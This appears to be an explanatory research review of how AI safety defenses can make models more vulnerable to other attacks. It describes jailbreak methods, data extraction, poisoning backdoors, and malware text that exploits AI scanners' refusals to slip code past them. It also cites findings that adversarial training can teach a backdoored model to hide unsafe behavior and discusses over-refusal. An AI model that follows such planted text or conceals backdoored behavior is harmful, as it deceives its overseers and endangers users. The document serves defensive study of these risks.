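# When Safety Defenses Make AI Models More Vulnerable to Other Attacks

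## What does it mean for a defense to make a model more vulnerable?

A safety defense is a change that a developer makes to an AI model, or to the software around it, so that attacks fail more often. Researchers mostly test a defense against the attack it was designed to stop. In some documented cases, the defense also made the model easier to attack in another way. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) call these side effects "unintended interactions" in their survey, *SoK*. The term also covers cases where a defense against one attack makes another attack less effective.

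### Attacks and threat models

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model do something its owner does not want, or to extract information the owner wants to keep private. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, capabilities and knowledge. One aim is to force wrong outputs, as when someone alters a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Another is to make the system unavailable to other users. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training data. If the training data consists of patients with a particular disease, this can reveal that someone has the disease. Chatbots and other generative models can also be misused, usually through a jailbreak,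 which is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Many can only send queries and read the replies. Some can study the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others slip their own records into the training data, which researchers call poisoning. An attacker may also know which defense is in place and design an attack to get around it, known as an adaptive attack.

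No defense covers all of this, so a careful developer writes down which attackers, with what access and aims, a particular defense should stop. This statement is called the threat model. Attacks inside the threat model are target attacks, and all others are non-target attacks. If a developer hardens a chatbot against single-message jailbreaks, for example, a jailbreak that takes many messages is a non-target attack, and so is membership inference. An adaptive attack can be either kind. If an adaptive single-message jailbreak works, the defense has failed to stop a target attack, which is a different fault from a side effect.

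### The defenses

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. For an image classifier, the training procedure searches for the small change to each picture that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly. Developers train language models on hostile prompts in a similar way.

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, typically using example refusals and human or automated ratings of its answers. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around this protection.

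Circuit breakers act on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Developers train the model to disrupt these states when it begins to produce harmful output, which tends to turn the answer into nonsense. Activation steering acts on the same states without retraining. The operator adds a fixed vector to them at run time, such as one that makes refusal more likely, and can remove it later.

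Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer contains, or no longer reveals, specific data or knowledge. A developer might use it to remove dangerous knowledge or to honor a person's request to delete their records. After unlearning, a model can still contain information it no longer reveals.

Filters use a word list, a statistical test or a second model to check what goes into a model or comes out of it, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a filter built on a language model can fail together with the model it guards.

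### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the result the attacker wants. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and on who or what judges the result.

In jailbreak research, an "attempt" usually means one goal, such as one harmful request from a test list, and researchers often allow several tries at it. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works one time in a hundred works about 60% of the time when the attacker can ask 90 times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2-7B, a small open model. On a single try, the model complied with none of 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When the researchers sent each request 100 times,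 it complied at least once with half of them, according to a second language model that scored the answers against written criteria.

The choice of judge can change the figure even more. The simplest judge, a keyword check, counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with the keyword check and 2.7% with the stricter judge, over the same 150 combinations of request and model. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

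Both problems affect any claim that a defense made things worse, because such a claim compares two success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy to clinical trials. Nobody would assess a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who did not. A defense is like the drug, and the undefended model is the control group. The defended and undefended models therefore have to be tested on the same requests, with the same number of tries and the same judge.

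Comparing two models with the same judge can still be misleading, because the judge may make different errors on each. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured success rate will be *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, which would happen if *t* and *f* were 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A defense often changes how a model words its answers, and that could easily change the judge's errors. For example, if a circuit breaker turns answers into gibberish, a keyword check for refusals would count them as successful attacks.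 A modest rise in measured attack success after a defense may therefore come from the judge, which is a reason to read the answers before trusting the number.

### Coverage gap, regression and new attack surface

Suppose a defense targets attack A, and B is a non-target attack. If B succeeds about as often with the defense as without it, the defense has a coverage gap. If B succeeds more often against the defended model than against the same model without the defense, the result is a regression.

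A defense creates a new attack surface when it makes possible an attack that could not exist without it, so there is no success rate against an undefended model to compare with. For instance, a filter that blocks every output containing an entry from a secret list might let an outsider work out the list from what it blocks.

People often confuse these outcomes, and a coverage gap is especially easy to mistake for a regression. The invented example below shows why, using two cases in which the defense does its intended job equally well.

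| Invented figures | A, undefended | A, defended | B, undefended | B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 60% | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Regression | 60% | 5% | 10% | 25% |

Readers can't tell how a defense affected an attack without the undefended model's score. Suppose the developer publishes only the defended model's scores, and attack B succeeds 70% of the time in one case and 25% in the other. The defense with the 25% score made B two and a half times as successful, while the one with the 70% score had no effect on B, even though its score looks worse. If the undefended rate in the second case had also been 25%, the result would be a coverage gap. If it had been 40%, the defense would have helped against B.

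A defense that causes a regression can still be worth having. Suppose A and B are both jailbreaks that yield the same content, and the attacker uses whichever works better. In the regression case, the attacker's best success rate drops from 60% to 25%. In the coverage-gap case, it stays at 70%, so the defense does not help against anyone who knows about B. But if A is a jailbreak and B is membership inference, the people whose records are in the training data face the extra risk, and fewer jailbreaks do not make up for it.

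The size of the increase also matters, as does how a paper reports it. The invented rise from 10% to 25% is 15 percentage points, or 150% in relative terms. In a test of 20 requests, it would mean five successes instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Measured cases don't always fit the table neatly. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested a privacy defense that limits the influence of any single training record, partly by adding noise during training. Its target attacks include membership inference. The paper also tested it against a non-target attack, a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger, on the three-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B. With 67 poisoned records out of about 67,000, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time without the defense and 2.0% with the defense at its strictest setting. With 673 poisoned records, the defended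 rate was about 50%. With 3,367, it was 98.6%, against 100% undefended, which is a coverage gap. Waheed and colleagues attribute this to the defense's design, because limiting each record's influence does little when thousands of records push the model the same way. The defense therefore gave a large accidental benefit against the smallest number of poisoned records and almost none against the largest, so a test at only one of those levels would have misdescribed it.

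### What counts as the same model without the defense

For a filter or a steering vector, the baseline is simply the model with the defense switched off. For a defense that retrains the model, the natural baseline is the model just before that training. This comparison leaves some doubt about whether the defense itself caused a change in vulnerability, because further training of any kind can alter how a model behaves.

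In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared defended models with their undefended bases on identical prompts. For four cases where another risk had risen, they also trained the base model on grade-school math problems instead, as a control, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defense. In one case, an unlearning method meant to protect privacy raised a small model's compliance with harmful instructions by 35.2% in relative terms, while the math training lowered it by 5.8%, which suggests that the defense caused the increase. In another case, a defense against bias raised compliance by 56.3% and the math training raised it by 19.9%, so perhaps a third of the increase came from the extra training itself.

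A model without refusal training is a poor baseline for testing whether that training makes jailbreaks more effective, because it will often answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Any increase in vulnerability has to show up under some other attack, or in a comparison with an earlier, weaker round of the same training.

### Lost usefulness and over-refusal

Defenses also make models less useful, which is a separate problem from vulnerability. The privacy defense that Waheed and colleagues tested lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 7.6 percentage points, which hurts users but doesn't help attackers.

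Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is normally a drawback of the same sort. But Meng and colleagues count it among their safety risks, under the name "exaggerated safety", so some of the increases in risk they report are cases of a model refusing harmless requests. This definition of risk seems too broad for judging whether a defense helps attackers.

A refusal becomes a security problem when someone can benefit from causing it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker triggers false alarms in a safeguard so that it blocks legitimate users' requests. In *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, Ferreira (2026) reported on malware containing text meant to trigger the safety refusals of AI security scanners so that they skip the malicious code. This text would be useless against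 a scanner without such refusals, so the refusals create a new attack surface here too.

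## How often does a defense raise other risks?

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest before-and-after test of how defenses affect other risks. Across 32 defended language models, half of the measurements of risks the defenses didn't target got significantly worse, and about a quarter got better. Many of these changes are small, though, and most of the risks measured aren't attacks.

### How the test works

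The test, CrossRiskEval, covers safety, fairness and privacy, with three measures for each. The safety measures are the toxicity of a model's answers to jailbreak prompts, the share of plainly harmful requests it doesn't refuse (called misuse), and over-refusal. The fairness measures are whether the model recognizes bias, whether it agrees with biased statements, and how it responds to direct questions that invite bias. For privacy, the test measures how far the model's judgments about sensitive situations depart from people's and what share of direct requests for private information it doesn't refuse. It also includes an extraction attack, an attempt to make the model reproduce real email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails.

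All nine scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. A defense against one kind of risk gets six scores for the other two kinds. If the average score was *r* before the defense and *r′* after it, then

relative change = (*r′* − *r*) / max(*r*, 0.001) × 100%.

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Each average comes from five runs. In each run, the defended model and its undefended base get the same prompts and the same random seed, which fixes the randomness in how a model picks its words. A paired t-test checks whether the five differences are large and consistent enough to be unlikely under chance alone (*p* < 0.05). Meng and colleagues call a significant rise a "conflict" and a significant fall a "synergy". A conflict is a regression, as defined earlier, only if the measure is an attack.

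The researchers built 18 of the defended models by applying each of six defenses to three small open models (Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma-2-2B). They kept only versions in which the defense reduced its target risk by roughly as much as its inventors had reported. None of the 18 lost more than 2.4 percentage points on a standard test of general knowledge, so the defenses hadn't simply broken the models. The inventors of various defenses had publicly released the other 14.

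That makes 192 comparisons. The researchers left out 26 in which the risk started at 0.05 or less and changed by less than 0.05, because even a small change from such a low baseline looks large in relative terms.

### The counts

Of the 166 remaining comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change, 83 for the worse and 45 for the better. Twenty-nine of the 32 models got worse on at least one measure.

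The two sets of models differ a lot. In the controlled set, 42 comparisons got worse and 37 got better, which is close to even. The balance depended on what the defense was for:

| Defense against | Effect on | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Safety risks | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Bias | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Bias | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy risks | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
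| Privacy risks | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Safety defenses reduced other risks in 17 cases and raised them in 9. One likely reason is that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses some prompts about stereotypes or private data. The clearest example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. As a safety defense on Llama-3.2-1B, DPO cut agreement with biased statements from 0.75 to 0.29. Bias defenses, by contrast, raised other risks in 22 cases and reduced them in 8, and most of the damage was to privacy.

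These totals don't predict what a particular defense will do to a particular model. DPO made Llama-3.2-1B's privacy judgments 28.3% worse, but improved those of the other two models by 8.9% and 3.3%.

In the released models, 41 comparisons got worse and only 8 got better. Bias defenses make up about the same share of both sets, so the mix of defenses doesn't explain this, but the released models have different bases and training setups. Meng and colleagues use them only to check that the side effects also occur in models they didn't build.

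Some of the biggest increases in the released set are hard to interpret because of their baseline. DAMA, which edits a model's weights to reduce gender stereotypes, raised Llama 2-7B's rate of not refusing privacy requests from 43% to 98%. But this was the pretrained version of Llama 2, without refusal training, so its refusals before the edit were not a deliberate safeguard.

### Mistral with Safe Unlearning

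The result can depend heavily on the choice of test, as one model shows. The Safe Unlearning defense trains a model on a small set of harmful questions so that it stops producing harmful answers, including under jailbreaks. Its inventors released a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with this defense.

When Meng and colleagues asked the defended model directly for private information, it refused every time, just as the undefended model had. Under the extraction attack, the undefended model gave the right email address in 33.8% of its answers and the defended model in 54.1%, a relative rise of 60.1%. This counts as a regression because extraction lies outside the defense's threat model.

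Testing privacy only with direct questions would have missed this. The same was true of bias. The score on direct questions stayed at zero, while agreement with biased statements rose from 0.19 to 0.49. However, the defended model's privacy judgments moved closer to people's.

The increase in extraction doesn't seem typical of Safe Unlearning. Meng and colleagues tested the same defense on four other models, and the extraction rate rose by 2.6 percentage points on one, 1.6 on another and almost nothing on the remaining two. Something about this version of Mistral or its training probably also matters, but the data aren't enough to identify it.

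### Is the defense responsible?

The math-training controls described earlier cover four cases. In the table, NPO is an unlearning method meant to protect privacy, and Unbias and Task Vector are defenses against bias.

| Model and defense | Risk that rose | Change with the defense | Change with math training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgment | +35.7% | +10.1% |
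| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgment | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The defense had a larger effect than the math training in all four cases, which is decent evidence that the defense caused at least part of the increase in risk. Meng and colleagues also link some of the increases to neurons involved in both risks. But they chose these four cases because the risk had risen. None of the four involves a safety defense or the extraction attack, so the Mistral result has no control.

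The math training also changed these risks by 6% to 20% in relative terms. Several of the 83 increases are no bigger than that, so ordinary fine-tuning might have caused them.

Other kinds of training can raise risks more than training on math problems did. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with matched models without that training. The reasoning models were often more toxic, more prone to stereotypes and more likely to leak private information, although nobody had applied a defense. A control that uses only one kind of benign training therefore can't rule out effects like these.

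Good training data can also make a model misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models only on examples that were appropriate in their own context, then tested them where the same behavior would be wrong. On privacy, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tests to find this kind of mismatch, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does in practice.

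*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured the effects of each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences, on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models got 31% better at spotting immoral actions, but stereotyping rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and privacy leakage rose by 12%. Most of the increase in stereotyping came from the first stage, in which the models imitate preferred answers, while most of the extra leakage came from the later stage, which trains on comparisons between answers. "Safety training" may therefore be too broad a category to blame for these changes.

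### How much weight the counts can bear

Chance alone would make about eight of 166 tests significant at the 5% level, so it can't explain the 128 that were significant. But the t-tests account only for randomness in how a model words its answers, not for variation from retraining the defense with a different random seed or writing different test prompts. For many of the released models, including the Mistral one, the five runs add little information because they all gave the same score to three decimal places.

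The comparisons also aren't independent. Each model supplies up to six of them, and the 32 defended models come from only 12 base models. One unusually fragile base model can add many conflicts to the total.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a change. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a topic, raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with biased statements from 0.415 to 0.424. This counts as one conflict, just like the rise in email extraction on Mistral. Relative changes can make small effects look large. After NPO, the 1B Llama's score on direct bias questions rose by more than 200%, but only from 0.02 to 0.15.

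The raw score changed by 0.10 or more in only 36 of the 166 comparisons. It rose in 27, so about one comparison in six got clearly worse by this stricter measure, and it fell in 9. In the controlled set, these large changes were nearly balanced, with 10 increases and 8 decreases. In the released models, there were 17 increases and 1 decrease.

Even that figure includes more than attacks. Over-refusal, privacy judgment and the three bias measures aren't attacks, and misuse and direct privacy requests involve simply asking the model. The toxicity measure uses jailbreak prompts, but it scores how offensive the answer is, not whether the jailbreak worked. Only email extraction is clearly an attack, and Meng and colleagues ran it on the 21 models with safety or bias defenses.

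The extraction rate for memorized data rose by five percentage points or more in seven of the 21 models and fell by that much in two. Six of those seven had defenses against bias, and the seventh was Mistral with Safe Unlearning. Two of the seven were versions of Gemma-2-2B, whose extraction rate varied so widely between runs that the increases may be noise. The best-supported side effect in the dataset is therefore that reducing bias can make memorized data easier to extract, at least in small models. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and all of them are at least two years old, so CrossRiskEval provides no evidence about today's leading systems.

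### Other broad measurements

Members of the same group later studied the effect of adding a second defense to a model that already has one. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 144 ordered pairs of defenses on six models of up to about 8 billion parameters and measured what share of the first defense's gain the second one undid. In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second defense reduced its own target risk but weakened the earlier protection. This happened in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a bias defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense.

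These counts include every setback, however small. In 26 of the 57 pairs, the second defense undid less than a tenth of the first one's gain. The researchers trained each pair only once, so they present the counts as a description of their runs, not an estimate of how common conflicts are. One conflict is harder to dismiss because it appeared on all six models. Adding a form of adversarial training after either of two bias defenses undid between 19% and 72% of the reduction in bias.

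Bias defenses also affect other biases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports 160 experiments on ten models. Each experiment targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession). In 31.5% of the checks on the other three kinds, the model's score got significantly worse. But the score for the targeted kind improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, so many of these defenses didn't work. The score also combines bias with basic coherence, so a model can score worse just by becoming less coherent.

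Activation steering has side effects too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three small models and reported absolute rather than relative changes in score. On Llama-3.1-8B, average side effects exceeded 10% on social behaviors such as flattery and on moral and political judgment. They were about 5% on the other two models, and effects on reasoning stayed below 2% on all three. These averages count shifts in either direction, and some come from steering that removes refusals, which is an attack. But in one case with a protective aim, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given also partly jailbroke the model.

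*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 finished models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Models with better safety training also tended to protect privacy better, with a correlation of 0.38. Privacy had little relation to most of the other measures. If safety defenses usually damaged privacy, one might expect a negative correlation.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because Deniz and colleagues compared different models rather than the same model with and without a defense. A careful developer may do well on both safety and privacy even if each safety defense slightly weakens privacy. Comparing product generations has the same problem. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o (90.2 against 51.4 out of 100) and scored much worse on privacy (69.4 against 91.1), but OpenAI changed much more than the defenses between the two, so the defenses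 may not have caused the drop in privacy.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that no model it tested behaved safely in more than 53.9% of privacy attacks. The successful attacks looked like ordinary work, such as summarizing or redacting a document. Safety training aimed at harmful requests could easily fail to cover these attacks. Without scores for the same models before that training, nobody can tell whether it also made the models more vulnerable to them.

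## Does adversarial training protect against one attack by exposing a model to another?

It sometimes does for image classifiers. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 found that adversarial training could make a classifier miss changes that alter what an image shows, leave it more vulnerable to planted backdoors, and make it reveal more about its training data. For language models, however, tests from 2025 and 2026 have so far found that adversarial training mostly helps against other jailbreaks too or makes little difference, with one clear exception.

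### How the training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average error L over pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average error after an attacker has altered each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The inner maximization searches an allowed set S for the most damaging change δ, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the error fastest. The outer minimization adjusts the weights, and training alternates between the two.

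The set S is the threat model in mathematical form. It usually limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter the whole picture slightly. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels, so an ℓ1 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels drastically. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Training against attacks limited by one norm does not guarantee protection against attacks limited by another, or against a small rotation of the picture.

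### A toy model with incompatible defenses

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resisting one kind of change to an input can rule out resisting another. In their example, each input is labeled +1 or −1. It has one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with it.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are also 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But for an input of class +1, the sum of the weak features has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

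An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the average of that sum from 300 to −300. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. An ℓ1 attacker who spends a total budget of 2 on the weak features only lowers the sum from 300 to 298, but the same budget is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

| The model relies on | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
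|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% right | 95% right | 0% right |
| The weak features | 99.9% right | 0.1% right | 99.9% right |

Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't solve the problem. If the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1, the input could be a +1 after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 after an ℓ1 attack. The two cases are statistically identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over both attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations.

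In the toy model, a classifier trained only for accuracy would rely mainly on the weak features, because together they are right more often than the strong one. It would therefore resist the ℓ1 attack. Training against the ℓ∞ attack makes it rely on the strong feature instead, which leaves it more vulnerable to the ℓ1 attack than it would be with no defense.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on real images don't show adversarial training against one attack making a model more vulnerable to another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos, the undefended model got every image wrong under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. Training against ℓ1 changes raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack to 53.4%, an accidental benefit. But the test of these two attacks couldn't have revealed a regression, because the undefended model's accuracy was already zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training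 against ℓ∞ changes left a coverage gap, with accuracy under an ℓ2 attack at 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for the undefended model.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer for every change in S. This makes sense only if no change in S alters the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human readers, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance attack because it exploits the model's failure to change its answer.

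Researchers automatically altered MNIST digits and asked 40 people to label the results. They then tested several models on the images that people no longer labeled as the original digit. When the attack limited the number of altered pixels, the undefended model matched people's labels 80% of the time, and the five robust models matched them 27% to 58% of the time. When the attack could instead change every pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3), the undefended model matched people's labels on 33% of the images, while a model trained against that limit matched them on none.

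These comparisons with an undefended model show regressions. The second comparison rests on few images, because the automatic method changed people's answers on only 21 of 100 digits at that limit. But every robust model did worse than the undefended one in every test, even when trained against changes below 0.1, and models trained against larger changes were more vulnerable.

The attack also worked on a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered 100 images within that limit. The model gave the original label for 96% of them, but its labels matched people's for only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched for 12%. The proof was correct, but its threat model assumed that the original label would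 stay right under any change within the limit, and often it did not.

Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues ran these tests only on MNIST because no one had achieved strong robustness on any other image dataset. They expected the same trade-off on other images once models became robust enough for it to matter.

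### Membership inference

Adversarial training can also weaken the privacy of the people whose data a model learned from. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared undefended classifiers with models trained under six defenses. Three of the defenses use a search procedure to find altered images and train the model on them. The other three are certified defenses, which calculate an upper limit on the worst possible error and train the model to lower that limit.

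The basic attack looks at how confident the model is in an image's correct label and guesses that high-confidence images were in the training data. Song and colleagues also tried versions that use the model's confidence after altering the image, or the worst-case confidence that a certified defense calculates. Half of the test images came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They measured each attack's advantage over guessing:

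advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%).

This is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. The table gives the defended model with the highest advantage on each dataset.

| Dataset | Undefended | Defended, basic attack | Defended, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.7% | 20.9% | 52.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 49.8% | 51.3% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 4.5-fold increase, comes from Yale Face, a set of face photos. It compares the best attack on each model, but the best attack on the defended model uses certified worst-case confidence, which Song and colleagues didn't calculate for the undefended model. With the basic attack on both models, the increase is 1.8-fold. The larger figure is still a fair measure of the risk, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. But the CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence that adversarial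 training itself causes leakage, because the advantage more than triples with the same attack on both models.

This happens because the model learns to give stable answers around its training images but not around new ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. This difference helps an attacker tell which images were used for training. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) offers the intuition that making a model less sensitive to changes in its training images makes it more sensitive to which images it was trained on.

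Two further experiments support this. Song and colleagues varied the share of training images they altered and, separately, the maximum size of the changes. Altering all of the images instead of half raised the attack's accuracy from about 67% to 76%. Raising the ℓ∞ limit on the changes from 2/255 to 8/255 had almost the same effect.

Defenses don't always have this side effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the three certified defenses lowered the attack's accuracy from 57% to 53% or less. These models fitted their training data poorly, so they revealed less about it.

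*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) revisited the question, using a method that compares models trained with and without a given image. Adversarially trained models again leaked significantly more about their training images than ordinary models did, largely because they memorized images that ordinary models don't. Images that were already easy to identify became little or no easier to identify.

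How much this helps a real attacker is less certain. *DeMem* (2024) argues for measuring how many members an attack can identify with few false alarms, instead of its average accuracy. If an attack is right 76% of the time for both members and non-members, and one person in a hundred is a member, only about 3% of the people it picks out will be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a leading attack's precision also dropped substantially on well-regularized models when members were rare. That result may not apply here, because an adversarially trained model can behave very differently on its training images than on new ones.

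### Backdoors

Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) poisoned 5% of the training images and compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
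| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

These regressions are large, and a certified defense produced them too. The cause is probably similar to the one in the toy model. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns that small changes can erase. Adversarial training pushes it toward features that survive such changes, such as a visible trigger.

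The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the poisoned images kept their correct labels. This makes the images harder to spot but also makes the trigger harder to learn. When the attacker also falsified the labels, the backdoor already worked nearly every time on ordinary models, so adversarial training had little room to make them more vulnerable. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the conference's published assessment of the paper, similarly objected that the results mainly showed that robust models rely on different features and so learn this type of trigger more readily.

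Later findings are mixed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies that found some trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that adversarial training can protect against certain trigger patterns, depending on the type and size of the changes used in training (the set S).

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to remove. Weng and colleagues applied a method that reconstructs likely triggers from a finished model and then trains the model to ignore them. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 65.4% to 1.1%. But two methods that look for poisoned images before training worked poorly.

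Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can teach a language model with a backdoor to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hides the unsafe behavior instead of removing it.

### Language models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defense against jailbreaks, but notes that the same problem has remained largely unsolved for image classifiers for a decade. Text adds a difficulty because an attacker has to choose whole words or characters and can't alter them slightly. Developers can train on real attack prompts, but finding strong ones takes a lot of computing power. Continuous adversarial training takes less. It makes small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, though most of the results don't correspond to any real text. Latent adversarial training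 does the same to deeper internal states.

*MixAT* (2025) gives the clearest example of training against one attack making models more vulnerable to another. It tested four open models on 40 harmful requests. One of the defenses trained the models only on persuasion attacks, which reword a harmful request as a persuasive argument. The table shows how this changed the models' vulnerability to those attacks and to AutoDAN, an automated attack that refines a jailbreak prompt over many rounds.

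| Model | Persuasion, before | Persuasion, after | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 45.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% | 10.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.5% | 55.0% |

On the largest model, AutoDAN's successes rose from 7 to 22 after the training. That increase is too large to be explained by the choice of 40 requests, but it could still be particular to one training run. The training was also least effective on this model against the attack it targeted. On the other three models, it made AutoDAN much less effective, so the result shows that adversarial training on one kind of jailbreak can make a model more vulnerable to another, not that it usually does.

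The same tests may contain a second case. RPO, a defense that adds a fixed, optimized text to the prompt without changing the model's weights, halved the success rate of one automated attack on Llama3-8B. But successes from handwritten jailbreaks rose from 33 out of 40 to all 40. If RPO was also meant to stop handwritten jailbreaks, then it failed against an attack it targeted, and the increase is not a side effect.

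Much more often, adversarial training protects a model against one attack and leaves it about as vulnerable to another. Continuous adversarial training of Llama3-8B cut the success rate of GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request, from 47.5% to 7.5%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, went from 67.5% to 70.0%, a difference of one request.

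*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports a broader test of six jailbreaks on six models, before and after continuous adversarial training. The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was on Llama-2-7B, where one jailbreak's success rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%, but a variant of the same training lowered that rate to 1.2%.

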